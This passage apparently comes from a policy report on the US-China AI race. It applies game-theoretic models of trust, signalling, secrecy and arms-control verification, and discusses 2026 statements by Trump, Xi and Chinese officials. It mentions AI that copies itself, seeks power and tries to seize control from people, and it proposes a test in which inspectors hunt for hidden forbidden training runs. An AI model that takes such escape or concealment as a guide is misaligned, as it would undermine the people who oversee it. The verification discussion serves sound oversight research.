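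In a prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves almost nothing, because each side races whatever the other says. Baliga and Sjöström warn that their results don't apply if moving first brings a large advantage. Talk can therefore help in an AI race if nearly all governments would prefer mutual restraint, but not if Aschenbrenner is right about how much the winner gains. Even in a trust dilemma, there is always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

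In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety while President Donald Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a sincere government and a deceitful one would both send Xi's message. The incident channel could be useful even if neither side learns anything about the other's aims, because it lets a government ask about an alarming event before reacting.

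### Four gestures a rival might see

A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI by how the sender bears the cost. The sender may stake its reputation on a public promise, bear the cost at once, spread it over time, or bear it at once and recover some of it later. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the question of how hard a signal is to fake, meaning to send without doing what it implies. Between rival states, it also matters whether the other side can see the gesture.

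Rivals can easily see that a release has been delayed, but a delay is also easy to fake. Anthropic once held back its Claude model until another company had released a similar one, giving up the chance to be first to market. A government seeking military superiority would give up much less by delaying, because it could keep using and improving the model in secret. Its rival would see only that the product was not on sale. A company's delay might still influence how a foreign government sees the state behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as part of American state power.

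*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing safety research among the trust-based ways to reduce racing, but leaves open the cost of softer commitments. A rival can read whatever a laboratory publishes. But even a state that plans to exploit its rival's trust doesn't want a foreign AI to escape control, so it would gladly publish a method that only prevented this. It would be more reluctant to publish a method that also made models more capable, since that would strengthen its rival. Publishing safety methods may make everyone safer, but it reveals little about a state's aims unless the methods are also worth keeping secret.

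Inviting outside testers is harder to fake, at least for the models they examine. CSET's examples of staking a reputation include public commitments to test AI models. But an exploiter could show the testers one model and train another elsewhere. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to believe both that the known systems are harmless and that there are no unknown ones. Access wide enough to convince a rival would amount to inspection. The rival may also doubt testers from the host country, while testers from its own side might learn secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even inspectors who only check a data centre's computing power could learn about its security systems.

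Easing American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China would be the most convincing of the four gestures. A United States bent on dominance would be very reluctant to help its rival keep up, and Beijing would see the chips arrive. That help also makes it the most dangerous gesture for a United States that wants only security, because Washington couldn't take the chips back. Beijing would learn about Washington's aims, but Washington would learn nothing about Beijing's, so China would have to answer with a gesture of its own.

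A state can announce a costly gesture without carrying it out. In September 2026, chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the United States had tightened its chip controls just before they met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Beijing judges gestures by their cost, it probably learned more from the tighter controls than from the agreement.

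Even real deliveries might not build trust. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a state often can't tell which issue motivates a rival's cooperation. The Shenzhen talks also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of American farm products, so Beijing could see any easing of chip controls as part of a trade deal.

### When the first concession could decide the race

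In Kydd's model, a state whose gesture isn't reciprocated can still protect itself in the second round. A fast AI race may not have a second round. If a country three months ahead pauses for three months and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up. If AI is also improving itself quickly by then, the leader may never recover, which makes the gesture as dangerous as the later decision to cooperate that it was meant to prepare for.

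The usual reply is to divide the concession into small steps and take each one only if the rival has matched the last. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2005) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with fixed total stakes divided differently between the rounds. The best approach was to "start small" and leave most of the stakes for the second round. In *Overcoming Mistrust*, Kydd (2000) showed that small first gestures can also overcome mistrust in a model with many players, which matters if more than two states are racing. In an AI race, each side might delay one model by a month, then delay another if its rival had done the same, so that neither could lose more than a month at a time.

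But a step small enough to be safe may also be easy to imitate. Suppose an exploiter makes each gesture 60 per cent as often as a security seeker does. If its choices were independent, five gestures in a row would raise a rival's trust from 33 to 87 per cent. But an exploiter waiting for a better opportunity would make all five, and the rival would have learned almost nothing. Small steps also take time, because each side has to see what the other has done before it continues. And without inspection, a step can build trust only if the rival can see it from outside.

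Patell and Guest explain why waiting may be so attractive. They study how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, rather than how states could slow down, but the same difficulty arises. A state that expects a decisive advantage wants to avoid being attacked before it gains that advantage, whether or not its aims are peaceful. An aggressive state has more to gain from the advantage, so it will make any early sacrifice that a peaceful state would make.

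If trust in the two-round game stays at 1/3 but exploiting a trusting rival in the second round is worth 10 to an exploiter instead of 3, an exploiter will imitate any gesture smaller than 3. A security seeker won't risk one larger than 2, so no gesture can distinguish the two. Gestures stop working once the prize for exploitation exceeds 7, or 3.5 if trust is only 10 per cent. Kydd's conclusion that some gesture will always work therefore holds only if the prize is not too large.

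A state's aims may also change, as Jervis and Glaser accept, and Patell and Guest add that even sincere leaders may be tempted by dominance once it is within reach. Yoder similarly argues that a rising power's good behaviour while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of what it will do later. Continued diplomacy can help a rival notice a change in aims, though perhaps not in time.

A gesture can still work if it makes betrayal less profitable. Easing chip controls does this by keeping the rival close behind, so there is less of a lead to exploit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could also place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, but a state that kept its promise would lose little.

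Losing the chips might not matter enough to a state with powerful AI. It could be so rich that they meant little to it, or strong enough to take them back by force unless the host destroyed them first. Patell and Guest consider reassurance more feasible if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one against them. A government with such doubts needs less persuading, so a smaller and safer gesture may be enough.

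## Does seeing a rival's progress make a race safer?

In some models of technology races, states that can see a rival's progress take more risks than states that have to guess at it. But people who want states to slow down usually want more openness too. Scher and colleagues made verification central to their proposed treaty, and Katzke and Futerman think states can escape a trust dilemma by checking on each other.

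### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models build on it. The race depends on:

- each team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, M. The larger M is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
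- each team's safety level, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
- enmity, E, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − E to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

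Suppose two teams each know only their own capability. A strong team can be careful and still probably win. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + E, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team can also see the other's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead and no longer on its own capability. The leader is ahead by a gap, d, and chooses a safety level, s. The laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, for a payoff of about s − d, or let the leader win, for a payoff of (1 − E)s. The leader can therefore prevent overtaking only by keeping s at or below d / E.

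If M = 2, E = 1 and the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 when it can't see the gap and 0.1 when it can, so seeing the gap raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 90 per cent. If the capabilities are instead 1.2 and 0.1, seeing the gap cuts the risk from 40 per cent to zero, because the laggard can't catch up.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities two teams might have.

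| Enmity (E) | Maximum capability (M) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. A team's knowledge of its own capability always does, but governments can hardly choose not to know their own. Seeing the rival's capability as well can make the race safer or more dangerous, as the last two columns show and Armstrong and colleagues recognise. Openness is safer when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a large difference.

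More competitors make an open race riskier. With M = 2 and E = 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 per cent.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which luck also affects who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. On their scale, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 65 per cent when it is 6. With a lead of 0.5, it wins 73 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 95 per cent when it is 6.

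They find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with E = 0.9 and M = 1.44, secrecy becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6. Below that, a state gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, and rivals that know they are close become much more careful. Rivals that can't see each other's capabilities adjust less, because the gap between them is larger on average and a little more luck hardly changes who wins.

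Even when a small lead nearly always wins, secrecy may not help much. If any lead wins, the model gives the same results as Armstrong's, and with the values in the main example, the risk of disaster is about 49 per cent with or without secrecy. If M is 2 instead, the risk is 30 per cent with secrecy and 38 per cent with openness. The case for secrecy therefore holds only if rivals are hostile, a small lead nearly always wins, and skill matters more than cutting corners in developing the technology.

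Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what they have to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were keeping the work secret and could forecast how long it would take. If AI follows the same course, openness may be safer early in the race but more dangerous near the end.

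The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases and use two to show how secrecy and openness can each make a race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In the same year the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit for all to see. The United States, which was close behind, sped up its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.

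The missile case fits the model only partly. In 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. According to the model, a state that learns it is far ahead should relax, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

The main model also counts only the winner's precautions. In AI, a company that comes second can still release a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for disasters caused by the loser's tests too, both states become less careful, because each state's own caution protects it from only part of the danger. Safety levels can fall by as much as 45 per cent when both states' tests matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability.

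### When the state behind cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology, each able to see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits until it has mastered the technology can use it without risk, but its rival may win first.

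The laggard's choice is easier to see in a simplified version. Count a shared disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of E, and suppose that the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Deploying pays if

**wE > d(1 − E)**

The laggard deploys if the expected benefit of avoiding defeat is greater than the expected harm of turning a defeat into a disaster. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and count the harm of a disaster as 1. If defeat is a fifth as bad as a disaster, the benefit is 0.04 and the harm is 0.08, so the laggard waits. If defeat is three fifths as bad, the benefit is 0.12 and the harm is 0.04, so it deploys. But if defeat is still three fifths as bad and the laggard is so far behind that it has only a 2 per cent chance of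 winning, the benefit falls to 0.012 and it waits.

The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile and only moderately far behind. In Stafford and colleagues' full model, too, a close race between hostile states can be safer than one with a clear leader. Armstrong's model gives the opposite result because its teams can't gain anything by waiting. In Stafford's, a state that has caught up can wait, build an equally powerful version more safely, and still have a fair chance of winning. The danger of being level with a rival therefore depends partly on whether there is still time to learn how to build AI more safely.

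Making the technology safer can also backfire. A laggard that has a 20 per cent chance of winning and thinks defeat is a fifth as bad as a disaster will wait when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If safety research reduces that risk to 4 per cent, the right side of the inequality falls to 0.032, which is less than 0.04, so the laggard deploys. The actual risk from its choice therefore rises from zero to 4 per cent.

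In one of Stafford's examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster each time is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would then always deploy. A much larger reduction would still make disaster less likely, and so would a small one between states so hostile that they would deploy anyway.

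These findings complicate the case for openness, because a state that can see into a rival's laboratory may also be able to copy what it sees. Stafford and colleagues warn that if cyber espionage ended secrecy, a state with no hope of winning the race could become a capable competitor. That state might be more patient if it caught up fully, but it might start taking risks if it caught up only partway.

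### Technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider whether the leader could share technology on purpose. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites.

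In one model, two states are trying to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the first to reach it a lasting advantage. The leader agrees to share one older discovery with the laggard for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap between them the same. In return, the laggard agrees to stop its own research. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on.

The deal often works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works with a gap of two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to win. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it has no reason to share its discoveries. In the same example, if defeat is made less harmful to the loser, no deal works whatever the gap, because the leader then has less to fear from a race and does better by keeping its discoveries to itself.

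Paying the laggard to stop may not work as well as sharing technology with it. The leader would pull further ahead during the payments, until it could stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even if one side can't see whether the other is complying. If the breakthrough is many steps away, or accidents are likely and severe, a laggard has little to gain from secret research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share discoveries on a fixed schedule.

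The nuclear precedent gives this some support. Several states capable of building a bomb refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it guaranteed them civilian technology. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances also explain part of this restraint, though, and some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

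The deal also requires restraint only from the laggard, while the leader goes on to build the transformative AI. A Chinese government that was three months behind and expected to be subjugated if it lost would have little reason to accept. The American government already restricts chip sales to China, and chips are less valuable than the discoveries it would have to share.

### Knowing strength and knowing compliance

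The teams in Armstrong's model have no agreement to keep. They learn how strong a rival is, and so whether they need to cut corners to win. Verification, by contrast, is meant to show whether a rival is doing what it promised.

The difference between knowing a rival's capability and knowing whether it has stopped training matters most when states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating. Stafford and Trager point out that information can then support cooperation in ways that a single-round model leaves out. A public test score reveals a good deal about a rival's capability but not whether it has stopped training its next model. A seal on idle chips reveals a good deal about whether training has stopped, but nothing about capability. The warnings in Armstrong's model apply much more to the test score than to the seal.

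Inspections that can reveal cheating often reveal other military information too. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to be open enough to catch a cheat, but not so open that the monitoring state learns enough to prefer attacking or building up its own arms.

How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on:

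- a, the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds in a given period
- q, the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't yet succeeded
- V, what the cheat gains from success
- k, what the project costs
- L, what the cheat loses when the agreement ends

If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, cheating doesn't pay when

**(a + q(1 − a))L ≥ aV − k**

With a = 0.1, k = 1, L = 10 and V = 50, monitors need to catch at least one secret project in three. If V is 100, they need to catch at least eight in nine. An agreement on superintelligence would probably be closer to the second case, because a state that cheated successfully might gain so much.

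Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Their result assumes that inspectors with enough access are certain to detect cheating. Inspectors who can go anywhere will find a missile factory, but they may not recognise an idea that makes AI training far more efficient.

### Three attempts at inspection

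Coe and Vaynman draw evidence from Iraq, which obstructed inspectors searching for banned weapons after the Gulf War of 1991. The American government took this as a sign of guilt, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. He had good reason to fear these visits, since the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

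Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have made limits on armies and air forces possible. Its stocks of war material had run low, a problem the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried that if inspections revealed the shortage, France would stop believing its promise of help against Germany.

The third example ended in an agreement. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles, with inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of the others. The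 two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

Better inspections may not be the whole explanation, because Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds. Coe and Vaynman say Soviet leaders had decided their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. The change of leadership could have altered both that judgement and the Soviet Union's aims. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can itself make arms control possible.

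An impartial inspector could in theory solve the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the infiltration in Iraq shows why they might not.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

The severity of the transparency-security trade-off depends partly on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It also depends on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

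Nuclear plants are hard to classify as civilian or military, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But they are separate from most of a country's industry and armed forces, so states have been willing to let inspectors in. By the late 1970s, space technology was both hard to classify and hard to separate from the rest of industry and the armed forces. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and armies and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it, and the talks failed.

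*The Manhattan Trap* puts ASI among the easy cases. Katzke and Futerman claim that an ASI project would be "highly distinguishable" from civilian AI and not integrated with the economy. That would be plausible if a government built ASI the way the United States built the atomic bomb, with dedicated sites and staff and a single purpose.

At the end of 2026, however, the companies closest to ASI sell general-purpose models to businesses, governments and the public. They train the next commercial model and the next step towards ASI in the same data centres, and the two are often the same model. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, can help protect networks or attack them. Inspecting such systems could expose economic and military secrets, which is the risk that worried Vaynman and Volpe.

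Katzke and Futerman could reply that ASI is not yet part of anyone's economy, but inspectors would have to stop it before it existed, when they could examine only chips, code and researchers that the economy already uses. Katzke and Futerman's argument also requires a sudden leap, which makes inspection harder because a dangerous project might look like an ordinary one shortly before the leap.

States could avoid having to judge a project's purpose by limiting all large training runs, including civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, so that nobody had to tell lorries from military transport. Such a ban is easier to check but much more expensive. Scher and colleagues' proposed limit on the scale of training has the same advantage and drawback.

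### What states could check

Without a rival's cooperation, a state can use satellites to find the rival's largest data centres and the power stations that supply them, and trade records to make a rough count of the advanced chips it has imported. Neither method shows what the chips are doing. In much of today's training, a model makes a huge number of attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. From outside, this looks like a model serving customers.

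States could learn more if they cooperated. Chips could keep records of their work, and inspectors could rerun random samples in a sealed facility to check the records. Like the missile sensor, such a system could show whether the work was allowed without revealing the model. But the inspected state would hold the chips and could try to tamper with them. It might also own undeclared chips, or find methods that needed less computing power than the agreed limit. These gaps matter most if a small hidden project could win the race.

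### Findings that would settle the matter

Researchers could use AI companies' track records to check whether close competition makes them careless. If companies test new AI systems for less time when a rival has just matched them than when they are well ahead, Armstrong's model describes a real danger. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the systems, since a company might have good reasons to test a familiar design more quickly.

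An experiment could separate the effect of seeing a rival's position from the effect of being close to that rival. Players would choose how much safety to give up in a race, and the experimenters would randomly assign which players could see the other's capability and how much a small lead was worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that openness will make players more careful when luck matters a great deal and may make them less careful when it doesn't. As in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, small stakes would limit how far the results apply to governments.

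A trial in a working data centre would provide the most useful evidence about verification. One team would hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work, and another would look for them with limited access. Security specialists would then list everything else the inspectors had learned. If the inspectors caught eight or nine in ten hidden runs and learned little about the models, states could check compliance without exposing how close the race was. If the inspectors had to read the code to catch that many, verification would also show each side how strong its rival was, and in Armstrong's model that knowledge makes close races dangerous.

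## Do governments fear losing control of AI more than losing the race?

A government can believe that losing control of AI would be far worse than losing the race, and still do better by racing. In RAND's model, the shared cost, c, is the extra chance of catastrophe that racing brings multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do. A government might put that harm at 1,000, on a scale where being first is worth 100 and being second 20. Losing control would then be more than 12 times as bad as coming second instead of first. But if the government thinks racing adds only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, c is 10, which is less than the 16 it gains from racing, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 2 per cent, c is 20 and the government is in a trust dilemma with a threshold of 80 per cent. At 5 per cent, the threshold is 32 per cent.

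Even a worried government will race if it doubts that its rival is worried enough to hold back, and it has to judge the rival's worry partly from public statements.

### What Trump said

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote six social media posts about AI. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissing the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world. He compared that idea to warnings about climate change. His claim is about how likely a disaster is. If the chance is zero, c is also zero, and racing is the better choice whatever China does.

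The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He added that people were raising concerns because the United States was so far ahead, and that they should not "kill the Golden Goose".

Trump's tone varied more than his position. One day before the "hoax" posts, he was "not against some guardrails", as Duster reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). On 8 November, *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. This is almost exactly the choice in the models, but he avoided it by saying the risks were manageable. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he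 didn't mind guardrails as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, and he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. His party had lost both houses of Congress five days earlier, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) notes, so he may have been responding to the election rather than to a new view of the danger.

Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on one word. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Bloomberg, in Business Standard, 2026) says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", as does *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relies on the White House press pool. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation rules out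 strong rules at home as well as abroad, while opposing "globalist" regulation would leave room for domestic rules, and perhaps for a bargain with Beijing. All three reports say he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

Trump's statements imply that he thinks the shared danger is small and the loss from coming second is large. He was mostly answering critics at home, so the statements may not reflect what American officials believe in private. They are probably not meant to deceive Beijing, though, because a government that hoped to exploit China's restraint would want to sound worried, like the deceitful governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

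### What Chinese leaders said

Xi has sounded more cautious. Standing beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, he said that the development of AI should be "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words a day earlier. Euronews reported that Xi repeated the call in Shenzhen. IANS reported that he also called AI and the digital economy engines of growth there and urged other countries to use AI more widely.

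Chinese policy documents address both the race and the loss of control. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2024 safety framework from a national standards committee lists among future risks AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to seize control from people. Neither document ranks that danger against falling behind. Some prominent Chinese scientists have been blunter. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a *Science* article that warns of an irreversible loss of human control. But scientists who sign such articles don't speak for the government.

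Chinese officials who call AI dangerous may also mean that rivals could use it against China. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order in the country. According to RTL Today, he called AI "the main battleground" of technological competition and singled out Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. Chen was worried about AI that Americans control. That fear makes losing the race look worse and so gives China more reason to race, whereas a fear that nobody could control the AI would increase the harm that all sides expect from racing.

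Chinese companies are also investing heavily. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute's example of Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plans show that the Chinese government lets a leading company pursue superintelligence openly, but not how the government itself ranks the dangers. This weakens the claim in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that only Washington appears to promote a race to superintelligence, at least if companies count as well as governments.

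Beijing also gives up little by calling for human control. China is behind, and any limit that applied only to American laboratories would help it catch up. Roytburg reports that Xi's main requests in September included looser American chip controls. In July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI. A reputation for responsibility helps with both aims. Xi therefore has reason to call for human control whether or not he fears losing control of AI.

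### How each capital describes the other

Trump has described China as no more cautious than he is. Hours before Xi spoke at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. In November he said that China had no restrictions like those under discussion in the United States. But China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, although mainly to control their output. If Trump believes what he has said about China, he will expect it to race.

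Official complaints on both sides are mostly about competition. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American models. Beijing has accused Washington of holding Chinese companies back in order to build a monopoly.

Even warnings about the shared danger can deepen this suspicion. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower AI development and for cooperation with China. But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials have reason to suspect a pretext when the person warning them of the danger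 also wants to hold China back.

Others in both countries see room for agreement. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing. Samm Sacks, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, thinks Trump and Xi could start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Such a statement could help in a trust dilemma, because each government needs to know that the other sees the danger. It would help more if each leader made it to a domestic audience that didn't want to hear it.

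### What surveys can show

Roussel and colleagues cite several surveys as evidence of concern about uncontrolled AI. In one, a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, depending on the wording of the question. In an older survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, 170 experts put the chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at 31 per cent on average. Median estimates for human extinction are usually about 5 per cent.

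Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk in their model on such surveys, and they attribute all of it to racing. But survey respondents were predicting how advanced AI would turn out, not how much danger racing would add. If careful development carried a 10 per cent risk of its own, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

They also cite three polls of American adults:

- In April 2023, YouGov found that 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.
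- In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 people found that 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity.
- In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 people and found that 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

Roussel and colleagues write that the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the Future of Life Institute's result, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll used a different question and was conducted more than two years earlier. Because the questions differ, the three polls can't show whether concern is rising either. None had respondents choose between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of losing to China, and none included anyone in China. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban, although that doesn't mean its figure is wrong.

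Even widespread concern may have little influence on policy. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as evidence that governments act on the danger. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the next month and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in May 2024. But Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in 2025, and he did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026, the Associated Press reports. American policy on AI changed sharply while a majority of the public remained worried.

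Voters' worries also don't imply a single policy. Many Americans oppose new data centres or fear for their jobs and their children's education. A president could respond to all of these concerns without asking any laboratory to delay its most advanced model. In China, leaders face no competitive national election, so a rival would learn even less from polls there about what the government will do.

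### What faster research changes

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

Faster progress raises the danger of losing control by leaving less time for safety research, but it also makes being first more valuable, since a lead of a few months may grow into a decisive one. The trust threshold in RAND's model is G / c, so whether faster progress raises or lowers it depends on whether G or c grows by the larger proportion. The figures here are illustrative.

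| | Gain from racing (G) | Shared cost (c) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| Only the danger doubles | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| Both double | 32 | 40 | 80% |
| The gain doubles, the danger rises by half | 32 | 30 | none high enough |

In his essay, Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down, but he also wanted to keep China behind. METR measured only how fast the models were improving, so its estimate can't show whether the desire to slow down or the desire to stay ahead will prevail in a government.

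Faster research also leaves less time to catch a cheat. In the repeated version of RAND's game, the threat of a mutual race deters cheating if the danger, c, is greater than hG, where G is the gain and h is the chance that AGI arrives before the other side can respond. Suppose G is 16, c is 10 and h is 40 per cent. Then hG is 6.4, so the threat works. If research goes twice as fast and the other side still needs as long to respond, h rises to 64 per cent. If G and c double as well, hG is about 20.5 and c is only 20, so the threat fails. Faster research that raises the gain and the danger equally makes no difference in a single round, but it can end cooperation that depends on punishing cheats.

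The speed-up may also be greater in one country than in the other. METR studied one American company, and if Chinese laboratories aren't speeding up as much, the American lead will grow. As in Roussel and colleagues' "subversion" world, a larger lead could make Washington more willing to pause, but not Beijing.

Beijing has limited means of judging any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. The precaution is reasonable for the company, but it leaves a foreign government knowing that an American laboratory is accelerating, with little information about how it is doing so or how well it can control the result.

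### What a government would give up

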